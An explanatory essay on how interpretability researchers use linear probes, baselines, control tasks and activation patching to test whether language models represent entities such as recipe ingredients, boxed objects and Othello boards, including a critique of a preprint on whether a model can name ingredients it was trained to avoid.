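# Detecting entity representations inside language models with probes and readouts

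## What it means for a language model to keep track of an ingredient

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It does this in many stages of arithmetic, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Some study how models represent entities, the things mentioned in a text, such as a character in a story, an object in a box, or an ingredient in a recipe. To find out whether a model represents a given entity, researchers mostly use probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations. A probe is one kind of readout, which is any procedure that turns an activation into a statement about its content.

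A short recipe shows what there is to detect.

> Put the flour and the sugar in the blue bowl. Put the salt and the yeast in the red bowl. Take the sugar out of the blue bowl.

A reader of this recipe can tell that the yeast is in the red bowl, that sugar came second in the list, and that the blue bowl now holds only flour. The recipe never states the last fact, which follows from its first and third sentences. A model that answers questions about the recipe correctly therefore needs information in its activations about which ingredients were mentioned, which bowl each went into, and what the last instruction changed. It need not store this information as a list of bowls and their contents.

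Real recipes require more than the one with two bowls, where almost the only task is to follow what happens to the ingredients. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, begin with an instruction to mix eggs, sugar, flour and baking powder in a bowl to form a light batter, and to make sure the final batter has no lumps. Before following what happens to the eggs, a reader has to notice that "a bowl" introduces a new thing while "any lumps" does not, and that the light batter and the final batter are the same batter.

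### Tokens, layers and two kinds of position

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If we simplify by counting each word and full stop in the recipe as one token, "sugar" first appears at token 6, the first sentence ends at token 11, and "sugar" appears again at token 25.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer assigns a vector to each token and updates it layer by layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process as a residual stream: each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on. If $x_i^l$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, then

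$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{(attention output)} + \text{(feed-forward output)}.$$

From here on, "an activation" means one such vector, at one token and one layer. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and a head at token $i$ adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j^{l-1} W,$$

where the weights $a_{i,j}$ determine how much the head takes from each token $j$, and the learned matrix $W$ determines what it copies. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

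Because $j \le i$, a head can use information only from its own token and earlier ones. The activation at token 6 is therefore the same whether or not the recipe later removes the sugar, so no probe of that activation can detect the removal. Detecting the sugar's current state requires an activation from the third sentence or later.

"Position" can mean two things, and papers often use the word for both. The *reading position* is the token from which a researcher takes an activation. The *item position* is an item's place in the list, so flour is 1, sugar 2, salt 3 and yeast 4. Sugar stays item 2 whether the researcher reads at token 6, at token 11 or at the end of a question. For example, a researcher can use the activation at the full stop, token 22 (reading position), to try to determine which ingredient is item 2 (item position).

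### Four claims in one phrase

"The model tracks sugar" can mean at least four things.

1. *Mention.* The activations contain the information that the word "sugar" occurred.
2. *Binding.* They link sugar to the blue bowl and not to the red one. A model could register four ingredients and two bowls and still have no information about which goes with which.
3. *Present state.* They contain the information that the sugar has left the blue bowl.
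4. *Use.* The model's answer depends on that information.

Binding and present state differ only for items that have changed. A model that used only the first two sentences would still place the flour, the salt and the yeast correctly, so it would score three out of four while failing the only item that tests whether it follows changes. Researchers can also test the claims separately. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained different probes on the same token for whether an object had been mentioned, whether it was in the box under discussion, and which box every object was in. The three sets of probes were not equally successful.

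Mention, binding and present state are claims about what an activation contains, so a readout can give evidence for them. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing an activation and observing the output, because use is a claim about cause and effect inside the model.

### Where the information could sit

Suppose the recipe continues with "The blue bowl contains the" and the model has to predict the next word. The information it needs could be in several places.

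One candidate is the ingredient's own token. The vector there starts out as the vector for the ingredient's name, so a head at the last token can copy the name from it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found this arrangement in Llama-7B. They gave the model statements such as "the apple is in Box F", followed by "Box F contains the", and found a group of heads at the last token that attend mainly to "apple". But the apple comes before its box in that sentence, just as the sugar comes before its bowl in the recipe, so the ingredient's token cannot yet hold the link between the two. Other heads supply the match using a signal for the object's place in the order of mention (an ordering ID).

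A later token could also gather the facts. By the full stop at token 11, the model has processed the flour, the sugar and the bowl, and attention can bring information about all three to that position. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, took activations from full stops because in preliminary tests they had found character traits more robustly there than at random tokens. Their texts describe people, so extending this finding to recipes is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

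The model could also leave the facts where they are and assemble an answer only at the last token, once the question has named a bowl. In that case, a researcher who reads the model's activations at the end of the recipe might find no trace of the blue bowl's final contents, even though the model gives them correctly five tokens later. These possibilities don't exclude one another, since the model could get the name "flour" from its own token and the information about the bowl in another way.

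### The box task

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from a test by Kim and Schuster that uses boxes instead of bowls. They avoided recipes because a model may have learned from its training text that eggs usually end up in a bowl, and could answer correctly without following the recipe. The box test reduces this problem because nothing in ordinary text makes it likely that, for example, a guitar is in Box 6.

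Kim and Schuster also wanted to rule out shortcuts that had inflated an earlier result. In 2021, Li and colleagues trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's activations while a text described someone pouring and draining them. The probe was right about 75 to 76% of the time. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beakers were in the same state as at the start. Another 24.9% had begun with liquid and ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction like "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right 86.8% of the time on these easy cases, but only 3.1% of the time on the remaining 12.4%, which required combining the initial state with later changes.

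Each scenario in the box task has seven boxes with at most three objects apiece, drawn from a list of 100 ordinary nouns. A first sentence gives the contents of all seven. Then come up to twelve operations, each of which puts an object into a box, removes one, or moves one between boxes. The text breaks off in an unfinished sentence about one box, and the model has to complete it. In one of their examples the opening begins "Box 0 contains the painting, Box 1 contains the bell", and five operations follow:

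1. the glass goes from Box 6 to Box 4;
2. a gift goes into Box 5;
3. the guitar goes from Box 2 to Box 6;
4. milk goes into Box 4;
5. the mirror and the sheet leave Box 3.

| Box | At the start | Changes | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | none | painting |
| 1 | bell | none | bell |
| 2 | guitar | − guitar | nothing |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | − mirror, − sheet | egg |
| 4 | chemical | + glass, + milk | chemical, glass, milk |
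| 5 | disk, wire | + gift | disk, wire, gift |
| 6 | glass, knife | − glass, + guitar | knife, guitar |

The correct completion of the unfinished sentence about Box 6 is the guitar and the knife. Order doesn't matter, but a missing or extra object makes the answer wrong. The same scenario yields a question about every box at the start and after each of twelve operations, 91 in all. Many are easy. Nothing happens to Boxes 0 and 1 in the example, so a model can copy their contents from the first sentence. A follow-up study, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), therefore separates boxes that no operation has touched from the rest.

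All this control makes the text unnatural. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, object that the task is closer to solving a puzzle or running a program than to reading. They wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and found human-level accuracy in a model with only 410 million parameters, whereas the 2023 experiments had found real tracking only in far larger models trained on code. I'd be careful with that comparison, because models of this size passed if they gave the right location a higher probability than a wrong one, which is much easier than listing everything in a box. Both tests also deal only with things that change place, so they don't cover what happens to sugar when it dissolves into a dough.

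### Changing an activation to see what it does

The usual test for use is *activation patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. Take two prompts that differ in one word:

- "Put the salt in the blue bowl. The blue bowl contains the", which the model completes with "salt";
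- "Put the sugar in the blue bowl. The blue bowl contains the", which it completes with "sugar".

The researcher runs the salt prompt and saves the activation at the word "salt" in, say, layer 10. Then she runs the sugar prompt, replaces the layer 10 activation at the word "sugar" with the saved one, and lets the model finish. If the model now answers "salt", that one activation was enough to change the ingredient in the answer. Repeating this at every token and layer shows where the ingredient's identity affects the answer. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, did this with a sock and a cup in a version of the box task where two boxes swap contents. The object's identity affected the answer from the object's own token. Information about the boxes had an effect mainly after the boxes swapped contents, and more strongly at the answer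 position than at the end of the sentence describing the swap.

A negative result is harder to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an answer may depend on two components together, and restoring only one of them then changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, is therefore too quick to conclude from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish between two directions of patching. Patching from a run that gives the right answer into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching the other way shows which ones the model needs to maintain it. Both directions can locate only information that differs between the prompts, so the salt and sugar pair can locate the ingredient but not the colour of the bowl.

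### Right answers and readable activations

Suppose the model completes "The blue bowl contains the" with "flour". Three different processes could produce this answer. The model may have updated an inventory when it processed the third sentence. It may have worked out the contents only at the end, from what went into the blue bowl and what came out. Or it may have made "sugar" less likely for every bowl because the recipe included an instruction to take sugar out of something. Tang and colleagues found evidence for this third process in the models they studied. The standard box task can't rule it out because no object there is in two boxes at once. A recipe could test for it by putting a second portion of sugar in the red bowl, removing only the first, and then asking about the red bowl. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural, and that a model could do better on the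 task because of some other ability, such as interpreting sentences compositionally.

It is no safer to infer that a model uses information because a probe can read it from an activation. The vector at token 6 began as the vector for "sugar", so a probe there would almost certainly detect sugar even if the model ignored the word when answering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this directly. It splits activations into many separate features and ranks them in two ways, by how closely they align with a probe's weights and by how strongly a small change in them affects the model's true-or-false answer. Many of the features that the probe relied on had little influence on the answer, though some mattered to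 both.

A model can use the same information for one task but not another. When Bogdan and Lindsey gave a model descriptions of several people in a row, the tokens describing one person also carried the traits of the person before. The model used this second copy to work out who came after whom. It did not use the copy to answer a plain question about whether anyone in the story was tall, although a linear probe could read the answer from it.

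## How a linear probe is trained to detect an item, and what its score means

A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, and the language model stays frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, were among the first to use such probes, on networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Unlike a thermometer, though, a probe has to be trained on examples, and most of the difficulty in interpreting its score comes from that training.

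To make a probe for sugar, a researcher would:

1. collect recipes, some with sugar and some without, and label them 1 and 0;
2. choose a layer and a reading position;
3. run each recipe through the model once and store the activation found there;
4. fit the probe's weights on most of the stored activations;
5. measure how often the probe is right on the remaining recipes;
6. repeat all this at other layers.

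If every recipe with sugar is a cake and every recipe without it is a soup, the probe can get a perfect score by telling cakes from soups instead of detecting sugar. Pairs that differ in one word, such as "the flour and the sugar" and "the flour and the salt", remove that shortcut.

Researchers often read the activation at the last token. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does this to probe whether a sentence, whose last token is usually a punctuation mark, is grammatical. In the recipe with two bowls, the last token would be a full stop. Researchers can also merge the activations of many tokens into one vector, as most of the probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) do, or train an "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each token. Merging shows less about where the model holds the item, because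 the merged vector may include the activation at the word "sugar" itself.

### Fitting the weights

For an activation $x$, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result $p$ is the estimated probability that the recipe contains sugar. Above 0.5, the probe's answer is yes.

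Suppose activations had only three coordinates. With $x = (0.5, -1, 2)$, $w = (2, 1, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, the weighted sum is $1 - 1 + 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and $p$ is about 0.62. Fitting means adjusting $w$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible over $N$ labelled recipes:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The bracket penalises confident mistakes. Our probability of 0.62 adds 0.47 to the sum if the recipe contains sugar and 0.97 if it doesn't. The last term discourages large weights, and the researcher tunes its strength $\alpha$ on separate data. As Alain and Bengio note, fitting a linear classifier this way is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum.

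A linear probe can still overfit. Activations in the language model Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, so the probe has 4,096 weights. With only 900 training recipes, some choice of weights will almost always label every recipe correctly, even if the labels are random. The training score therefore means very little, and researchers report the score on recipes the probe has not seen.

Choosing the layer can inflate that score too. If someone tries 32 layers and reports the best test result, that result is partly due to luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only parts of the training data and then scores it on data not used in the choice.

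To detect several ingredients at once, the researcher gives the probe one output for each:

$$p_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 5.$$

This amounts to five separate linear probes that take the same activation as input. The image probes of 2016 used a different function, softmax, which forces the probabilities to add up to one. That suits a picture that belongs to a single class, but in a recipe with butter and sugar, the probabilities of the two ingredients could not both be close to one.

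### What a guess would score

A probe's 94% accuracy is unimpressive if 94% of the recipes lack the ingredient, because always answering "absent" gives the same accuracy, called the base rate. A probe can reach the base rate without using the activation, by setting $w$ to zero and storing the frequency in the bias. Here, a bias of about −2.75 makes the probe estimate a 6% chance of presence for every recipe.

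When a probe is tested on several ingredients, its score on each should be compared with that ingredient's own base rate. Always guessing the most frequent label across all the ingredients is a weaker baseline, because it doesn't account for garlic being common and heavy cream being rare. A probe can beat that baseline by learning how common each of the five ingredients is, without learning anything about any particular recipe.

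A probe can also pick up information about a rare ingredient without its accuracy improving. Suppose the activation of a chowder recipe raises the probe's estimate for cream from 6% to 40%. Because 40% is below the 50% cutoff, the probe's answer is still "absent" and its accuracy doesn't change. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on recipes with the item and the accuracy on recipes without it, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen recipe with the item gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without it. It equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it would reflect the chowder's higher estimate because it doesn't use a cutoff.

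### What the probe learns by itself

A probe may beat the base rate because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied this with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb or one of 43 other types. If a probe can identify the word "sugar" from its vector, it can memorise that "sugar" is a noun. It would then label "sugar" correctly even if the model had no representation of nouns.

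A control task shows how well a probe can memorise labels. One experiment used activations from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. Its control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Sugar" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. No language model could have learned this assignment beforehand, so a probe that predicts it must have memorised it word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tagging task minus its accuracy on the control task.

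| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probes have a hidden layer, an intermediate set of units that lets them combine coordinates in ways a weighted sum can't. A probe with 1,000 hidden units is only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it is far better at learning the random ones. The linear probe memorises less, but still gets 71.2% of the random tags right. That figure measures how much the probe can memorise, not how much of its 97.2% accuracy on the real tags comes from memorising.

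Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scores 96.6% on the real tags, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity is higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have higher accuracy only because the identity of each word is easier to extract there. A researcher looking for the layer that best represents sugar could be misled in the same way by comparing accuracy alone.

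*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) contrasts the preference for simple probes with the view of Pimentel and colleagues, who argue from information theory that researchers should use whichever probe performs best, however complex. Their view makes sense if the question is whether the information is present in any form. But the recipe's text already contains all the information about its ingredients, and a powerful enough probe could learn to interpret the recipe itself. Alain and Bengio make a related point by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of the same image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from it. A linear probe measures how accessible the information is, which seems more useful for finding out what a model has worked out about the sugar.

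Selectivity also depends on how the control is built. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity is negative at every stage of the model's training for two tasks about sentence structure. The true labels in those tasks depend more on context than on the word, so memorising random labels word by word is easier than the real task. On tasks where the test words never occur in the probe's training data, the control probe has an $R^2$ below zero, so selectivity is higher than the real score. Selectivity therefore can't be read as the amount of information in the model.

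In recipes, a probe's likely shortcut is often something other than the word, such as an ingredient's position in the list. Flour tends to come early, so a probe for flour might detect "early in the list". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that could help test for this. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed, and patches from early positions succeed more often. One control gives all activations from the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC, so they detected more than position.

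### Reading the word off the page

A probe may detect only that the recipe contains the word "sugar", which is not enough to support a claim about what the blue bowl now holds. It is enough to support a claim that sugar was mentioned, and if the probe succeeds at the full stop, it also shows that attention has carried the information there from token 6.

One way to measure the effect of the words is to train a second classifier on the text alone. The usual choice, TF-IDF with logistic regression, counts words, gives more weight to those that occur in few texts, and ignores almost all word order. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both a classifier of this kind and always guessing the most frequent label. This rule is a sensible minimum for facts that the text only implies,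 but it is too strict for mentions, because a search for the word "sugar" is always right and no probe could beat it.

The size of the gap varies a lot. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sets several baselines side by side for a task with ten emotions:

- random guessing scores 10.0%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels 10.6%;
- word counts score 54.6%;
- a probe on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer has processed them, scores 54.5%;
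- the best probe, at layer 11, scores 63.6%.

Against chance, the layer 11 probe gains more than 50 points. Against the words, it gains nine.

Sometimes a probe has no clear advantage over word counts. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests whether probes can tell from Qwen3-8B's activations which files are locked after a series of commands. The probes reach a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for word counts, and the uncertainty range of the difference includes zero. A short program that replays the commands gets every file right, so the text does contain enough information to determine the answer.

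*Structured but Silent* (2026) gives a contrasting example. Its probes classify queries by the capabilities a model needs to answer them. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B get all three labels right 60.5% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for three text classifiers. Texts whose wording suggests something other than their meaning are probably the most informative ones for testing a probe.

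A researcher can also remove the telltale words from the text. A probe that seems to detect sadness in "I was devastated by the loss" may only be detecting the word "devastated". For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman, a clinical psychologist, therefore wrote 96 short scenes with no emotion words. In one, a table is set for two, the coffee is cold, and a photograph stands next to a small urn. Probes in six models separated such scenes from neutral ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The probes did worse without emotion words at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, by 1.1 to 1.9% in models with eight or nine billion parameters and by 4.6 to 6.7% in models with one billion.

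This is good evidence against the simplest kind of keyword detection, but weaker evidence against word counting in general, because Keeman compared the probes with fixed lists of emotion words. A word-counting classifier trained on the scenes could learn that "urn" goes with grief. Keeman spread each emotion over three topics, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

The equivalent for recipes would be to train a probe on recipes that name sugar and test it on ones that only imply it, such as "Stir the white crystals in a dry pan until they melt and turn amber." If the probe detects sugar there, it is responding to more than the word "sugar".

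### Five banned ingredients

In the single-author preprint *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) applied probes to ingredients. The aim was to find out whether Llama 3.1 8B, after being trained to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, could still name those ingredients as the banned ones.

Agarwal trained the model in two ways. In the first, the model imitated recipes in which a program had replaced every banned ingredient with a substitute, such as olive oil for butter. In the second, it wrote its own recipes and was rewarded for leaving the banned ingredients out. When asked what it would put in a dish, the untrained model left out all five banned ingredients for 4% of dishes, and the trained versions did so for about 90%. But the trained versions were worse at listing the ingredients they avoided. The untrained model named an average of 0.48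 of the five, compared with 0.16 for the model trained by imitation and 0.07 for the one trained by reward.

The probes were meant to test whether the activations nevertheless contained the information. For 900 dishes, Agarwal took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began writing the recipe, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. The label for each ingredient was 1 if the model's recipe left it out. At each layer, Agarwal trained a linear probe with five outputs and a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 256 units. The linear probe has about 20,000 parameters, and the nonlinear probe has just over a million. The test used another 100 dishes, for a total of 500 yes-or-no decisions.

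| How the prediction was made | Correct | Against the per-ingredient base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label, all ingredients pooled | 65.0% | −12.4 |
| Most frequent label for each ingredient | 77.4% | 0 |
| Best linear probe (layer 24) | 81.6% | +4.2 |
| Best nonlinear probe (layer 24) | 83.8% | +6.4 |
| The model's own statement of what it would use | 87.8% | +10.4 |

The best probe scores 18.8 points above the pooled figure but 6.4 points above the base rate of each ingredient, or 32 decisions out of 500. Agarwal rightly treats the second comparison as the relevant one. Even the 6.4 points may slightly overstate the probe's advantage, since its score is the highest of eight on the same 100 dishes, from a single run. At layer 8, both probes match the base rate exactly for all five ingredients, so at that layer they had learned only how often each ingredient appears.

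### Why only soy sauce and sugar

Almost all of the gain comes from two ingredients. The table gives the figures for the 100 test dishes. Agarwal states how often the recipes left out garlic and cream. The other three frequencies follow from the pooled figure, which could be 65% only if most recipes also left out butter, soy sauce and sugar.

| Ingredient | Recipes that left it out | Base rate | Gain of the best probe |
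|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic | 19 | 81% | at most 1 point |
| Butter | 73 | 73% | at most 1 point |
| Heavy cream | 94 | 94% | at most 1 point |
| Soy sauce | 72 | 72% | +14 points |
| Sugar | 67 | 67% | +16 points |

Agarwal's explanation is that soy sauce and sugar have the most balanced labels, while the model's behaviour with the other three is close to constant. This is convincing for cream, because only six test recipes contained it, so a perfect probe could have gained at most six points. To gain any, the probe would have had to find some of those six without wrongly flagging as many others. Its failure to do so is very weak evidence about whether the activations carry information about cream. Balanced accuracy or AUROC would have been a fairer test.

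The explanation doesn't work for butter. Recipes left out butter 73 times and soy sauce 72 times, yet the probe corrected half of the errors that guessing makes on soy sauce and almost none on butter. The labels may be part of the reason. Agarwal identified ingredients by matching strings of text, with no human check, and a simple search for "butter" also finds peanut butter and butternut squash. The use of butter may also be harder to predict from the name of a dish.

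That last possibility leads to the main weakness of the experiment, which Agarwal discusses at length. A recipe can lack soy sauce because training taught the model to avoid it, or because the dish never had any. A Scandinavian salmon dish, for example, wouldn't contain soy sauce however the model was trained. The prompt names the dish, so the activation surely carries information about it, and a probe could predict soy sauce fairly well from the cuisine, and sugar from whether the dish is a dessert. The probe gains on exactly the ingredients for which information about the dish would help most. Agarwal therefore treats the 6.4 points as an upper limit on what the probe detected about the ban itself.

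The ingredient frequencies make the result look even weaker. Garlic appears in 81 of the 100 recipes. Agarwal doesn't specify which version of the model wrote them, but the two that had learned the ban left out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes or more, so neither could have used garlic so often. The frequencies fit the untrained model much better, or a third version that kept using the banned ingredients because its training failed. If either wrote the recipes, there was hardly any ban for the probe to detect, and it predicted ordinary cooking habits.

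Agarwal decided against the obvious test, keeping only dishes that normally contain the ingredient, because nobody can say objectively which dishes those are. Agarwal instead proposes moving to computer code, where one can check mechanically whether a task calls for a forbidden function. Two easier checks would already help: running the same probe on each version of the model, and training a text classifier on the dish names. If the classifier also gained six points, the probe's gain would give no reason to think the activations carry information beyond the dish's name.

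### The last layer and the model's own answer

At layer 32, the last one, the linear probe drops to 68.4%, nine points below the base rate, while the nonlinear probe scores 78.4%. Agarwal concludes that the information that survives to this layer is weaker and less linearly organised. The weakening makes sense because the model is about to convert this activation into probabilities for the first word of the recipe, which doesn't require information about soy sauce. Alain and Bengio found the reverse in the image classifier ResNet-50, where probe errors fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% near the end. But their probes predicted the same classes as the network's last layer.

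The gap is poor evidence for a nonlinear code. If the information were present only in nonlinear form, a linear probe should score at the base rate, which it can always reach by ignoring the activation. This one scored nine points lower, so it must have learned patterns from the 900 training dishes that didn't hold for the new ones, or its fitting must have gone wrong in some other way. The nonlinear probe beat the base rate by five decisions out of 500. Its lead over the linear probe at layer 24 is 11 decisions, and with 256 hidden units it is also the kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang found to be larger than necessary.

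When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the model gave lists that matched its later recipes in 87.8% of decisions, a higher score than any probe's. Agarwal infers that the information is available when the model generates text, and that the trained models fail specifically at listing their bans on request. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe gets one activation, while the model can process the question and write out a whole list. The list and the recipe also describe the same dish, so they would largely agree even if the model had no ban to report.

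All of these predictions are about a recipe that doesn't exist yet. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the name of a dish, but no ingredient has been mentioned unless the name includes one, as "garlic bread" does. Predicting future text from one activation is generally hard. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict which token a model will produce several steps later. In ordinary text, the probes are no longer clearly more accurate than a simple word-frequency baseline by eight tokens ahead. Agarwal's task is easier in that the ingredient may appear anywhere in the recipe, but it covers a much longer stretch of text. A probe could therefore score low for butter here even if the model represents butter well once a recipe has mentioned it. To test that, a researcher would have to give the model a recipe that contains butter and take the activation from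 a token after butter is mentioned.

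## Why a linear probe can miss an item that the model represents

A probe gives a false negative when it fails to detect an item that the model represents. If a probe for saffron does no better than guessing, the model may have no information about saffron. But the researcher may also have read the wrong token, chosen labels that don't match the categories the model uses, used a type of probe that can't decode the model's representation, or had too few recipes containing saffron. All of these produce the same low score, and each needs a different test.

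### The wrong token

In the recipe step "Add the baking powder and stir," the activation at "baking" can contain at most a guess that "powder" comes next, so a probe for baking powder should read from "powder" or later. Even a probe for the word "baking" may fail there.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied what the activation at one token reveals about its neighbours. They trained linear probes to read the activation at one token and predict the token at a fixed offset from it, where −1 is the previous token, 0 is the token itself and 1 is the next token. They trained probes for offsets from −3 to 1 at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on about 428,000 tokens of ordinary text. They then tested the probes on statements about known subjects, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", keeping only statements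 that the model had completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b).

At the last token of a subject's name, the probes quickly became less able to identify that token and the ones before it in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, a probe on the activation at "Wars" would no longer identify "Star", or even "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this drop erasure. It did not occur at earlier tokens of the same names, but it did occur at the last token of names in Wikipedia articles and of words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, such as "northeastern", which becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". They suggest that the model overwrites the pieces while it forms a representation of the whole.

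The model had completed these statements correctly, so it can't have lost the subject. A researcher who looks for "baking" at the token "powder" could therefore conclude that the ingredient is missing at the token where the model has combined the two words into one representation.

The information about the pieces may not be gone. The evidence for erasure is that a linear probe, trained mostly on other kinds of tokens, fails to recover the information, which might have moved to directions that the probe doesn't use. The study also didn't test ingredients. Its search for other sequences with the same pattern found a few ordinary phrases such as "processing elements", which makes "baking powder" a plausible candidate, but the search missed most of the split words in the text.

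To test whether a probe missed an ingredient because it was trained at the wrong token, a researcher can label recipes by the whole ingredient and train a separate probe at each token of its name and at several later tokens. The later tokens should include those of a question about the recipe, since a model may gather some facts only when a question requires them.

### The wrong label

The best-known false negative in this field involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. The model received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

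To predict legal moves that well, the model presumably had to compute the state of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than their 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

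A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". "Mine" means the colour of the player about to move.

| Prediction for each square | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Most likely state at that point in a game | 61.8% |
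| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels describe the same board, and a player who knows whose turn it is can translate between them:

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Black? | Mine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | white | 0 | 0 |
| White | black | 1 | 0 |
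| White | white | 0 | 1 |

If $B$ is 1 for a black disc, $M$ is 1 for "mine", and $W$ is 1 when White is to move, then

$$B = M \oplus W.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Suppose one direction in the activation has the value +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Black discs are then at +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. In training data that includes both players' turns, black discs have each value equally often, and so do white discs, so a linear probe can't use this direction to tell the colours apart. The linear probes' actual accuracy is close to what this would predict. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that got all of those right and guessed the colour of every disc would score 53 + 23.5 = 76.5%.

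In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes neurons that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the opposite pattern on even moves. A linear probe trained only on odd moves was nearly perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on even moves when he flipped its answers.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model used these directions. They pushed its activations from "yours" towards "mine" for one square and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the push. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which used the nonlinear probe to edit activations, averaged 0.12. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost identical accuracies with the new labels, from 90.8% at the first layer to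 99.5% at the last. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the original experiments to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

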